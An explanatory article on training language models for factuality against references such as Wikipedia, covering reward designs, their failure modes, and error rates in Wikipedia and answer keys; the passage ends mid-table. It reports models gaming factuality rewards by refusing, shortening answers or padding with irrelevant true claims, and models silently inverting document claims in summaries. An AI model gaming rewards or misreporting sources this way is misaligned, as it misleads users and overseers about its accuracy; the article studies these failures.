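# Factuality training when the reference is wrong, outdated or contested

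## How a check against a reference becomes a training reward

Factuality training is further training of a language model in which statements earn a reward if they pass a check against a reference. The reference may be Wikipedia, a collection of web pages, a database or an answer key. Developers train models this way because a language model first learns to continue text plausibly, and plausible text is often false. Models state invented dates and prizes in the same tone as real ones, a failure that researchers call hallucination. Human fact-checkers could catch much of this, but they are too slow and expensive to give the hundreds of thousands of verdicts that training needs. Instead, a program compares each answer with the reference and uses agreement as a proxy for truth.

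Rewarding agreement with the reference instead of truth is harmless where the reference is right. But references contain errors, outdated entries, and claims on which informed people disagree, and the training procedure can't detect these because it has no other source of facts.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Ilse Varga, a chemist invented for this example. The model writes: "Ilse Varga is a Hungarian chemist. She was born in Szeged in 1931, taught at the University of Pécs until 1988 and played the viola in an amateur quartet."

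A program first splits this text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. This text has seven: her nationality, her profession, her birthplace, her birth year, the post at Pécs, the year she left it, and the viola. A search program then retrieves relevant passages from the reference, here an encyclopedia article about Varga. Finally, a checker, usually another language model, compares each claim with the passages and returns a verdict. Suppose Varga did play the viola, but the article doesn't mention it. Suppose also that the article confirms the first five claims and gives 1986 as the year she left Pécs. Then five claims are supported, the claim about when she left is contradicted, and the viola claim has no evidence for or against it.

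Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built this procedure to grade models, not to train them. They split texts into claims because whole sentences proved too coarse a unit: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For an answer $y$ with atomic claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

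$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

Varga's biography scores 5/7, or 71%. In the first human-annotated round, ChatGPT averaged 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%.

Min and colleagues checked whether a chosen source supports each claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense, since in their view truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. They assumed that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim counts equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. None of these assumptions requires the source to be correct or current. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there.

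### From a verdict to a changed model

In the language of reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number attached to an answer. Training shifts probability towards answers with high reward, normally with a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \,\big]$$

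Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference.

The first systems to train on FActScore ranked answers before training began. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write ten short biographies for each of 355 people, as well as answers to medical questions. They scored each text against Wikipedia, paired the texts, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs, then raised the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. With Llama-2 7B, wrong claims per biography fell from 5.19 after supervised fine-tuning alone to 2.00, while correct claims rose from 12.19 to 17.06. Human raters confirmed a gain for the older Llama-1 model, scoring its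 biographies at 0.582 before the training and 0.846 after. But the raters worked from a Wikipedia article that Tian and colleagues had specified, so their scores also measure agreement with Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs relevant, high-quality reference texts, which may not exist for niche subjects.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Flame*, extended the approach from biographies to general instructions, applying the factual reward only to prompts that call for facts. Their reference was a Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2021. In a pilot experiment, they found that training a model on more factual text can make it less factual. Biographies written by a model with access to retrieved passages scored 55.4 on FActScore, against 39.1 for the same model without retrieval. When they used the retrieval-assisted biographies as the preferred examples in DPO, the trained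 model scored only 23.5. When they chose both preferred and rejected examples from the model's own biographies, it scored 41.6. They suspect that unfamiliar facts in training text encourage a model to state things it has no knowledge of. Factuality training has since worked mostly by selecting among statements that the model already produces. This selection only roughly matches human judgment. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found, the ranking correlated with that of human annotators at only 0.34 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement).

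DPO, in its basic form, learns from a fixed stock of answers. Online reinforcement learning has the policy write fresh answers throughout training and scores each as it comes. The approach became popular in mathematics and programming, where a known solution or a suite of software tests can supply the reward automatically. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples $n$ answers to the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

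$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The update raises the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, within a limit on how far one step can go. An answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, not on the reward's absolute size. If three of four answers pass a check and get a reward of 1 while the fourth gets 0, the three each have an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

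### The rewards of 2025

A biographical paragraph has no test suite, so systems that extended GRPO to factual text had to use a reference and a checker instead.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the reasoning into atomic facts and compares them with passages from a Wikipedia dump of 1 November 2023. The reward includes the share of these facts that the passages support, as a number from 0 to 1. It also includes +2 for a correct final answer, +1 for declining to answer or −1 for a wrong answer, and a further +1 or −1 for format. KnowRL therefore relies on two references, an encyclopedia for the reasoning and an answer key for the final answer.

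On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave wrong answers 78.00% of the time before training and 57.67% after. Refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%, which leaves about 1.7% correct both before and after, so the drop in errors came entirely from more refusals. The reward for Wikipedia support seems to have contributed little to this drop. When Ren and colleagues rewarded only format and Wikipedia support, the error rate was 80.67%, worse than with the format reward alone (74.00%). Rewarding format and the final answer lowered it to 60.67%.

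At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned to long answers and to a live reference, Google Search, which the system queries for evidence during training. They started from VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence on the web. The share of supported claims makes a poor reward by itself, because a model can raise it cheaply by writing less, or by writing true things beside the point. When the team asked one early model who Leon Wildes was, it produced a single sentence calling him an immigration attorney and then a long run of correct facts about immigration law. The final reward has three terms:

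$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. A malformed answer gets −1. The team used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

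Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's precision, the share of its claims that were supported, rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and its supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. Training with the first term alone gave slightly higher precision, 69.7%, but the judge preferred those answers only 43.5% of the time. The main model sets $\lambda$ to zero, so its balance between precision and answer quality comes from the relevance term.

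Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped the splitting. Their checker, the open model Qwen3-32B, reads a whole answer beside the retrieved passages and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so one wrong date gives Varga's entire biography a 0. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

The reference for this reward is a fixed set of web pages for each prompt. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google using the OpenAI model's original response to each prompt, which they call the "ground-truth response", and stored up to ten of the resulting pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. They stored the pages for speed, because a typical run of 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts a step and eight answers a prompt, requires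 256,000 verdicts. Human annotation at FActScore's $4 a text would cost about a million dollars for that many. But the stored pages can become outdated, and searching with an existing answer is likely to favour pages that resemble it and share any mistakes it contains.

The results tables show large effects on Qwen3-8B:

| | Starting model | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
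| Wrong short answers, average of two tests | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Wrong answers on PopQA (facts about entities) | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

As with KnowRL, the model improved mainly by leaving things out. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA it answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as the 20.2% before training, which suggests that training reduced guessing without removing knowledge.

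Both long-form rewards are now standard comparisons, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses them as its two reinforcement-learning baselines. It is less clear how reliable the published gains are. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods, including Flame, KnowRL and Meta's, and none reproduced in full. Using one base model and a common benchmark of four datasets, they found no significant improvement over the untrained model except in two long-form cases. Their run of Meta's method had only a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against that method, and they did not test the binary reward. Their diagnosis, that the rewards favoured length, format or brevity, is more useful than the scores. Training had moved the models towards whatever the check gave credit for, and 36% of the biographies from the Meta-style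 model contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the prompt.

### True claims that the reference omits

The claim about Varga's viola is true, but the article doesn't mention it. The design of the reward determines how such a claim is treated. FActScore and the systems of Tian, Lin, Ren and the Meta team count a claim as a failure unless the reference supports it. The binary reward counts only contradictions as failures, and its instructions explicitly tell the checker to allow information that is missing from the documents.

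Four possible answers about Varga show the difference. The first is the original, and the other three omit the 1988 date, the viola, or both. The advantages come from the GRPO formula, with the four answers as the group.

| Answer | Share supported | Advantage | No contradiction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With date and viola | 0.71 | −1.3 | 0 | −1 |
| Viola, no date | 0.83 | −0.1 | 1 | +1 |
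| Date, no viola | 0.83 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 | +1 |

Under the first rule, deleting the true claim about the viola raises the reward as much as deleting the claim that contradicts the article, so the best-scoring answer has neither. A model trained this way learns to leave out what its reference leaves out. The second rule doesn't penalize the claim about the viola, but it wouldn't penalize it if Varga had never played one either, because it allows any fabrication that the reference doesn't cover.

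Omissions of this kind are common enough to matter. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. For seven of them, the annotator had typically read the whole Wikipedia page without finding the claim. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which may well be true. Three more were annotators' mistakes, typically made because the information was missing from the subject's own page; in one case it was on a different page. A web search covers more sources than Wikipedia alone and should miss less, though it will still miss facts about obscure people.

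Counting only contradictions does not make a good reward by itself either. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were not contradicted, it drifted towards true statements of little relevance. An all-or-nothing reward, given only when no claim was contradicted, worked better, but a model can still earn it by saying very little. When the penalty for departing from the starting model was too weak, the model gave brief, uninformative replies.

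### When the reference has an entry and the entry is defective

A lenient rule can help when the reference doesn't cover a point, but neither rule helps when the reference has a misleading entry on it. For example, Varga may have left Pécs in 1988, and an editor may have typed 1986. Real wrong entries turn up even in small samples. PerplexityAI took one of the same 30 claims from a Wikipedia sentence that credited a film with several awards for a debut director, while a table in Wikipedia listed one.

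The article may instead describe Varga as living in Pécs, years after she moved away. Any stored reference accumulates stale entries like this one, which were true when written but have since become false. The Wikipedia dump that *Flame* used was already two years old when the paper appeared.

Or Varga and a former colleague may both have a serious claim to the first synthesis of a compound. Historians of chemistry are divided, and the article names the colleague. This claim is contested, meaning that competent, informed sources disagree about it at the same time. A checker that faithfully follows the article will mark an answer naming Varga as false, along with the correct 1988 and her present address, and GRPO will make all three answers less probable.

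## Agreement with a source and agreement with the facts

The checker correctly rejects 1988 as inconsistent with the article on Varga, which gives 1986. The problem is treating this verdict as a judgment about when Varga left Pécs. The verdict measures faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, rather than correctness, which is agreement with the facts. A statement can be faithful to one document and unfaithful to another, but its correctness doesn't depend on which document the checker uses.

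Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, argue that language models tend to conflate the two properties because they assume that documents are right. Their examples, from questions that people typed into a Tencent search engine, cover all four combinations:

| | Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and correct | How strong can vodka be? | 96%, for a Polish rectified spirit | 96% |
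| Faithful but incorrect | What does a seller owe for failing to deliver? | Three to ten times the price, under the E-Commerce Law | The same, though the law sets no such ratio |
| Unfaithful but correct | How many calories are in 100 g of ham sausage? | No figure | About 212 kcal |
| Unfaithful and incorrect | Why learn to sketch a cube? | Nothing to support the answer | To learn to combine square and round forms |

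The sausage answer is unfaithful because the source doesn't address the point. The 1988 date for Varga is also correct but unfaithful, in her case because the article contradicts it.

A model can give an incorrect answer even when its source is accurate. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a model is asked "When was the novel 1984 written?" and given a document stating that the novel was published in 1949. The model answers that George Orwell wrote it in 1949. By their account he wrote it in 1948, so the answer is wrong although the document is right. Strictly speaking, the document doesn't support the answer either, but a checker that looks for the title and the year together could easily accept it. Ma and colleagues worry that a model given only a penalty might learn to treat the document as false, when the real error was to use a publication date to answer a question about writing.

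### A reward model that judges both properties

To separate faithfulness to a source from factual correctness, Ma and colleagues built the Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM), which scores answers for use as rewards. Human annotators produced its training data by labelling 8,648 answers to 2,133 search queries in two stages. One annotator marked each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the retrieved documents. A second annotator saw that label, used web searches, reference works and specialist databases to decide whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason that started from the faithfulness label. The annotators judged 86.86% of the 93,322 sentences correct.

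The TRM learned to give each sentence a faithfulness score, a reason and a correctness score, in that order. For the claim about the E-Commerce Law, it gave a faithfulness score of 1 and a correctness score of 0, with the reason that the law specifies no ratio. Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate scores, with faithfulness weighted half as much as correctness. This helped consistently only when they added an extra reward for catching incorrect sentences, which were rare in the data.

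The TRM was compared with an outcome model, which learns from one score for the whole answer, and a process model, which learns from a correctness label on each sentence. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.256 | 32.2% |
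| Process model | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Each test query had about four answers, so guessing would identify the worst one roughly a quarter of the time. Even the best version missed it in more than 60% of cases. Judging faithfulness first added almost nothing on its own, and most of the TRM's advantage over the process model came with the written reasons. The TRM also scores new sentences without the searches that the annotators made, so it weighs the documents against its own memory, which may also be wrong.

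Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with GRPO, using the TRM and a second model that scored usefulness as rewards. The number of answers without a false sentence rose from 48 to 59 on 94 hard search queries, and from 66 to 86 on 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. With the TRM as the only reward, the counts were 50 and 84, and the average share of correct sentences on CRUD fell from 90.8% to 89.5%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, with human notes on known errors for the search queries but not for CRUD. Ma and colleagues did not train a policy on faithfulness alone, so the experiment does not show how much the correctness step adds to an ordinary check against documents.

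### Changing the reference and changing the world

Conformity is a property of a policy, whereas faithfulness and correctness are properties of statements. A policy conforms on a question if it gives the reference's answer because that answer is in the reference, so that changing the reference's answer would change the policy's.

This definition suggests a test with two parts. Hold the world fixed, change the reference, and see whether the answer changes. Then hold the reference fixed and change the world. For a given question, let $R$ be the reference's answer, $w$ the true answer and $a(R,w)$ the policy's answer. The two pure cases are

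$$a_{\text{conforming}}(R,w) = R \qquad\qquad a_{\text{truth-tracking}}(R,w) = w$$

Take the year in which Varga left Pécs, and suppose that this time the article starts out right:

| | Reference | Truth | Truth-tracking policy | Conforming policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1988 | 1988 | 1988 | 1988 |
| Change the reference | 1986 | 1988 | 1988 | 1986 |
| Change the world | 1988 | 1990 | 1990 | 1988 |

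When a reference supplies training rewards, "change the reference" means editing the entry and training the model again. "Change the world" has to mean changing both the departure date and the traces it left elsewhere, such as in the university's staff records or in other texts the model has learned from, because no policy could respond to a fact that left no trace.

The two policies give the same answers wherever $R = w$, so they earn the same rewards there, and adding more such questions can't distinguish them. They differ only on divergent questions, where the reference's answer is not the true one. If 20 questions in 1,000 are divergent, a check against the reference scores the conforming policy at 100% and the truth-tracking one at 98%. This arithmetic doesn't settle whether training actually produces conforming policies.

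One wrong answer doesn't prove conformity either. A model that answers 1986 may have picked up the error from copies of the article in its original training text. If it still said 1986 after training against an article edited to read 1984, it would be mistaken about Varga without conforming to the reference. A truth-seeking policy can also fail the first part of the test, because it will follow the article if that is its only evidence. To tell truth-seeking from conformity, we need cases where the policy has good independent evidence that the reference is wrong.

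### Verifiability on Wikipedia

Wikipedia, the reference in several of these systems, has a verifiability policy that requires that people can check that information comes from a reliable published source. An editor who is certain of a fact must still wait for such a source to publish it before adding it. An earlier version of the policy stated that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth".

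The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel criticized that wording in MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008), calling verifiability an appeal to the authority of other publications. His main example was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and composer whose Wikipedia entry described him as a film director because he had made one short experimental film. Lanier kept removing the description, and other editors kept restoring it because his knowledge of his own career was not a published source. The entry changed after the website Edge published an essay in which Lanier complained about it. The essay gave editors a source to cite for a correction that had been true all along.

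*Verifiable but not false*, an explanatory essay by Wikipedia editors, defends the phrase against its critics and denies that it ever meant indifference to truth. The policy makes a published source necessary for inclusion but not sufficient, and editors may agree to leave verifiable material out. Where reliable sources disagree, a separate policy on neutral point of view applies. Garfinkel grants that the rule makes sense for a site that can't verify who its editors are, since anyone could have claimed to be Lanier. Among anonymous strangers, asking for a source may well produce more accurate articles than asking each editor to judge the truth. But the rule excludes some true statements by design, and it offers little protection when a reputable publication gets something wrong.

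A reward based on Wikipedia therefore checks claims against the facts only indirectly. The article used to judge a claim is supposed to reflect a published source, which may itself be wrong. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite its articles as sources, because users generate the content, but factuality training often uses them as sources.

### When deferring to a source is reasonable

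It can still be reasonable to follow a source that contains errors. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2008) argued that Wikipedia should be compared mainly with what people would otherwise consult, which is mostly the other free websites that a search engine returns. He concluded that, by this comparison, people are probably better off with Wikipedia than without it.

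A small calculation shows how strong the case for deference can be. Suppose an encyclopedia is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a reader's memory on 80%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, and the probability that it is the encyclopedia is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} \approx 0.83$$

So a reader who notices a conflict should usually still defer to the encyclopedia. But this depends on how reliable the reader is on the question at hand. For someone like Lanier, who is perhaps 99% reliable about his own career, the same formula gives the encyclopedia only a 16% chance of being right. A good average record supports deferring to the encyclopedia by default, but it doesn't justify ignoring strong evidence about a particular entry.

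Philosophers disagree about how far to defer to an authority. Under Linda Zagzebski's "Preemption Thesis", as described in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief, and the fact that the authority holds it should replace all of their own reasons on the matter. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such an authority can even be an object, so an encyclopedia might qualify. On the rival "total evidence" view, the authority's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. The calculation above fits the total evidence view better, because it allows unusually good private evidence to outweigh the authority's opinion.

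A reader who defers in Zagzebski's way would look like a conforming policy in the table about Varga. But if the reader learned that the encyclopedia's dates for Hungarian academics were often wrong, they would have reason to stop deferring on those dates, while a purely conforming policy would keep giving them.

Fallis adds that even a fairly unreliable source is useful to people who trust it only as much as it deserves, but that they should also check an independent source when a lot depends on the answer. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and a copy adds little corroboration. This matters for rewards that rely on web search, because ten retrieved pages may all derive from one article. Some fields may have nobody suitable to defer to. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) quotes Patrick Hurley's view that politics, morality and religion have practically no authorities because their questions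 are so hotly contested.

### Summarizing a false document

Summaries seem to be a problem for these definitions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that describes a study concluding that the Sun orbits the Earth. A good summary will repeat this false claim, and it will change whenever the document does, which looks like conformity.

The puzzle goes away because the user asked what the document reports. A summary that attributes the finding to the study is therefore both faithful and correct. Changing the document would change the correct answer, so the conformity test applies only to questions whose true answer doesn't depend on what the reference contains. For example, it applies to "When did Varga leave Pécs?" but not to "What year does the article give?"

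In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail at this kind of reporting. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in the claim, which models would be expected to accept in one and reject in the other. Twenty-two models and intermediate training versions summarized each document in one sentence.

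Every aligned model reported the claims it rejected less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported only 66.7% of the claims it rejected faithfully. On contested subjects, where the models had no firm view, the gap was close to zero. The gap was 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version.

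The worst failure was silent inversion, where a model reports the opposite of what the document says without indicating the change. Given a study that "confirmed" that 2 + 2 = 5, such a model writes that the study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4. The arithmetic is right, but the summary is both unfaithful and incorrect, because the study did not confirm that. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silent inversions on safety-related documents rose from 6.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.9% after DPO. Claude Sonnet inverted only 1.3% of these documents but refused to summarize 46.6%, though a user can at least notice a refusal.

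The results show that models sometimes override a source with their own beliefs without disclosing it to the reader. They don't measure conformity to a training reference, because these documents came with the prompt and had played no part in the models' rewards.

A model can be open about such disagreement by stating separately what the document claims and what is true of the world. Zahraei and colleagues counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim and separately noted that the claim might be wrong. Instructing models to report only the document's content, without their own knowledge or judgment, raised faithfulness in most of the 15 models tested but lowered it in five. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, had often added such notes when summarizing documents about social groups. The instruction ruled out the notes, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points. Changing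 the training signal worked better. When they rebuilt the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries of rejected claims were preferred, the gap in the retrained model fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

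## Wrong entries in Wikipedia and in answer keys

The harm a faulty reference can do in training depends first on how often it is wrong. Counting Wikipedia's errors directly would require a more accurate source on the same millions of subjects, and there isn't one. Counting the places where Wikipedia passages contradict each other is easier.

### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a program for finding contradictions within Wikipedia. CLAIRE takes an atomic claim from one article and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that conflicts with it, looking up technical terms and distinguishing people who share a name. A language model then scores how likely a contradiction is, and a person decides whether there is one.

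Semnani and colleagues drew 700 claims at random from English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 23. From this, an estimated 3.3% of claims contradict another statement in Wikipedia, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million claims. They treat the estimate as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

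One of their examples is François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table of the dukes dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker will reject a correct answer if it retrieves this table instead of a passage with the 1515 date.

The Châtellerault claim comes from FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims labelled by whether Wikipedia's text and tables support them. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% (±0.5) of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia, so an annotator who had opened a different article could have labelled them refuted. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that are each supposed to have only one answer, the figure was 4.0% (±1.1).

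The team collected 331 confirmed contradictions from widely read subjects in a dataset called WikiCollide. Numerical contradictions make up 54.7% of them, and in 23.0% of all cases the two numbers differ by one unit. One article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, while another dates the seal that carries it to about 2690 BC. In a case with a larger difference, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth year as 1902, which makes him 34. Logical conflicts make up another 17.5%, and the rest involve definitions, the order of events, mistaken identity, categories and places.

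Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%. The rate is 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. The appendix describes these as rates of "potentially inconsistent" claims, the paper's term for claims that CLAIRE has flagged but no one has yet confirmed. This explains only part of the gap, because CLAIRE flagged just 6.3% of the whole sample, and the subjects not named would need very low rates to bring the average down that far. Each subject also has few claims, because the sample of 700 is divided among many. The figures are weak evidence that history is less reliable than mathematics, and they shouldn't be used as error rates.

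The 3.3% figure counts claims that conflict with another claim, so it isn't the share of Wikipedia's claims that are false. When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If every conflict paired one true claim with one false one, only about half of the 3.3% would be false. Some conflicts may involve no real error, such as the 10.6% in WikiCollide that come from different definitions of a term.

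But the method also misses every error that Wikipedia repeats consistently or mentions only once. If the article on Ilse Varga says she left Pécs in 1986 and no other article mentions her departure, CLAIRE has nothing to compare the date with. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 3.3%, but the figure is evidence that wrong entries are common enough to turn up regularly in training.

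### How false entries survive

Wikipedia's volunteer editors remove most deliberate falsehoods quickly. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles (articles about invented people, things or events) that editors had caught and deleted. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of the review that new articles go through. About 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, and its chances improved with age.

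These figures leave out undiscovered hoaxes. They also leave out false statements in articles about real subjects, because Wikipedia had no way to tag a single fact as false, so researchers had no list to study. These statements are a bigger concern for factuality training than hoaxes are, because the prompts are mostly about real people and things.

A hoax article is hard to spot just by reading it carefully. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax article next to a genuine one and asked them to pick the hoax without following links or searching. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier reached 86% on the same pairs by also using the creator's editing history and the number of other articles that mentioned the subject. A checker given only a few retrieved passages has neither kind of information.

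A false entry becomes much harder to remove once other publications have copied it. In circular citation, a journalist takes a claim from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor later cites the journalist's report as the source. The entry then appears to satisfy Wikipedia's rule that information must come from a published source.

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* documents a hoax that lasted ten years. In February 2012, during a lecture that warned students not to rely on Wikipedia, a student named Alex edited its article on toasters to credit the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters's toaster among great British inventions. A year later Alex wrote a full article about the inventor and illustrated it with an edited photograph of himself. He kept adding claims, including one about lighting on the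 London Underground. He told the BBC that when news outlets repeated his claims, he cited the coverage and the claims "would become fact."

More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish government website used the toaster as an example of the nation's inventiveness. The hoax ended in 2022, when a 15-year-old thought the photograph looked edited and posted about it on an online forum. According to several of the BBC's sources, Frank Shailor of General Electric, who applied for a patent in 1909, developed the first commercially successful toaster.

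During those ten years, a reward based on Wikipedia would have favoured answers that named MacMasters. Adding a web search would have helped little, because the newspapers, books and official pages all traced back to the same edit. CLAIRE could have caught the error only if another Wikipedia article had named a different inventor.

Unintentional errors can also last for years. Editors sometimes cite a scientific paper that a journal later retracts. The median time to correct such a citation was 3.68 years in a study described in Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

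Text written by language models is another source of unreliable entries. Wiki Education, which supports student editors, looked at articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds contained information missing from the real source cited for it. Such information may still be true, but the citation doesn't support it, and a checker that reads the article without opening the source will accept it.

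### Errors in answer keys

People write answer keys one question at a time and check them more carefully than most Wikipedia sentences, but they often use Wikipedia as a source. SimpleQA, the test on which KnowRL reduced wrong answers, is a well-documented example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*) built its 4,326 questions at OpenAI and kept a question only if two people independently reached the same answer. They also required answers that would not change over time, which keeps most outdated answers out of the key.

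As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and found that 15 were grading errors and that in 13 the third person had misread a source or answered incompletely. They traced the other 28 to faults in the questions or the key, and estimated the error rate at about 3%. Common faults included ambiguous questions, questions with several right answers, and reputable sources that disagreed. Wikipedia and History.com, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

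This check has the same weakness as CLAIRE. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and if all three people read the same wrong article, their agreement would hide the error. One part of a more recent test, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), depends even more on Wikipedia. It measures what models remember without searching, and every answer must have explicit support in Wikipedia because the designers wanted questions on material that models had probably seen in training. An error in Wikipedia can therefore enter the answer key, and a model that has learned the same error will get credit for it.

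In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They cut most of the questions because they were near-duplicates, covered overrepresented topics, or relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content, not because the answers were wrong. The original had 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. If the sources for these dates share a mistaken convention about what counts as a founding, many answers in the key could be wrong for the same reason.

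Haas and colleagues then checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicts between sources, comparing the original web pages with the results of several models that could search. They corrected the answer where they could and otherwise removed the question. They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For example, the original key gave 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader had marked an answer of 2,111,532 wrong.

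The table shows how the score of one unchanged model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, shifted with these repairs. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicts over names, dates and places resolved | 1,117 | 56.1 |
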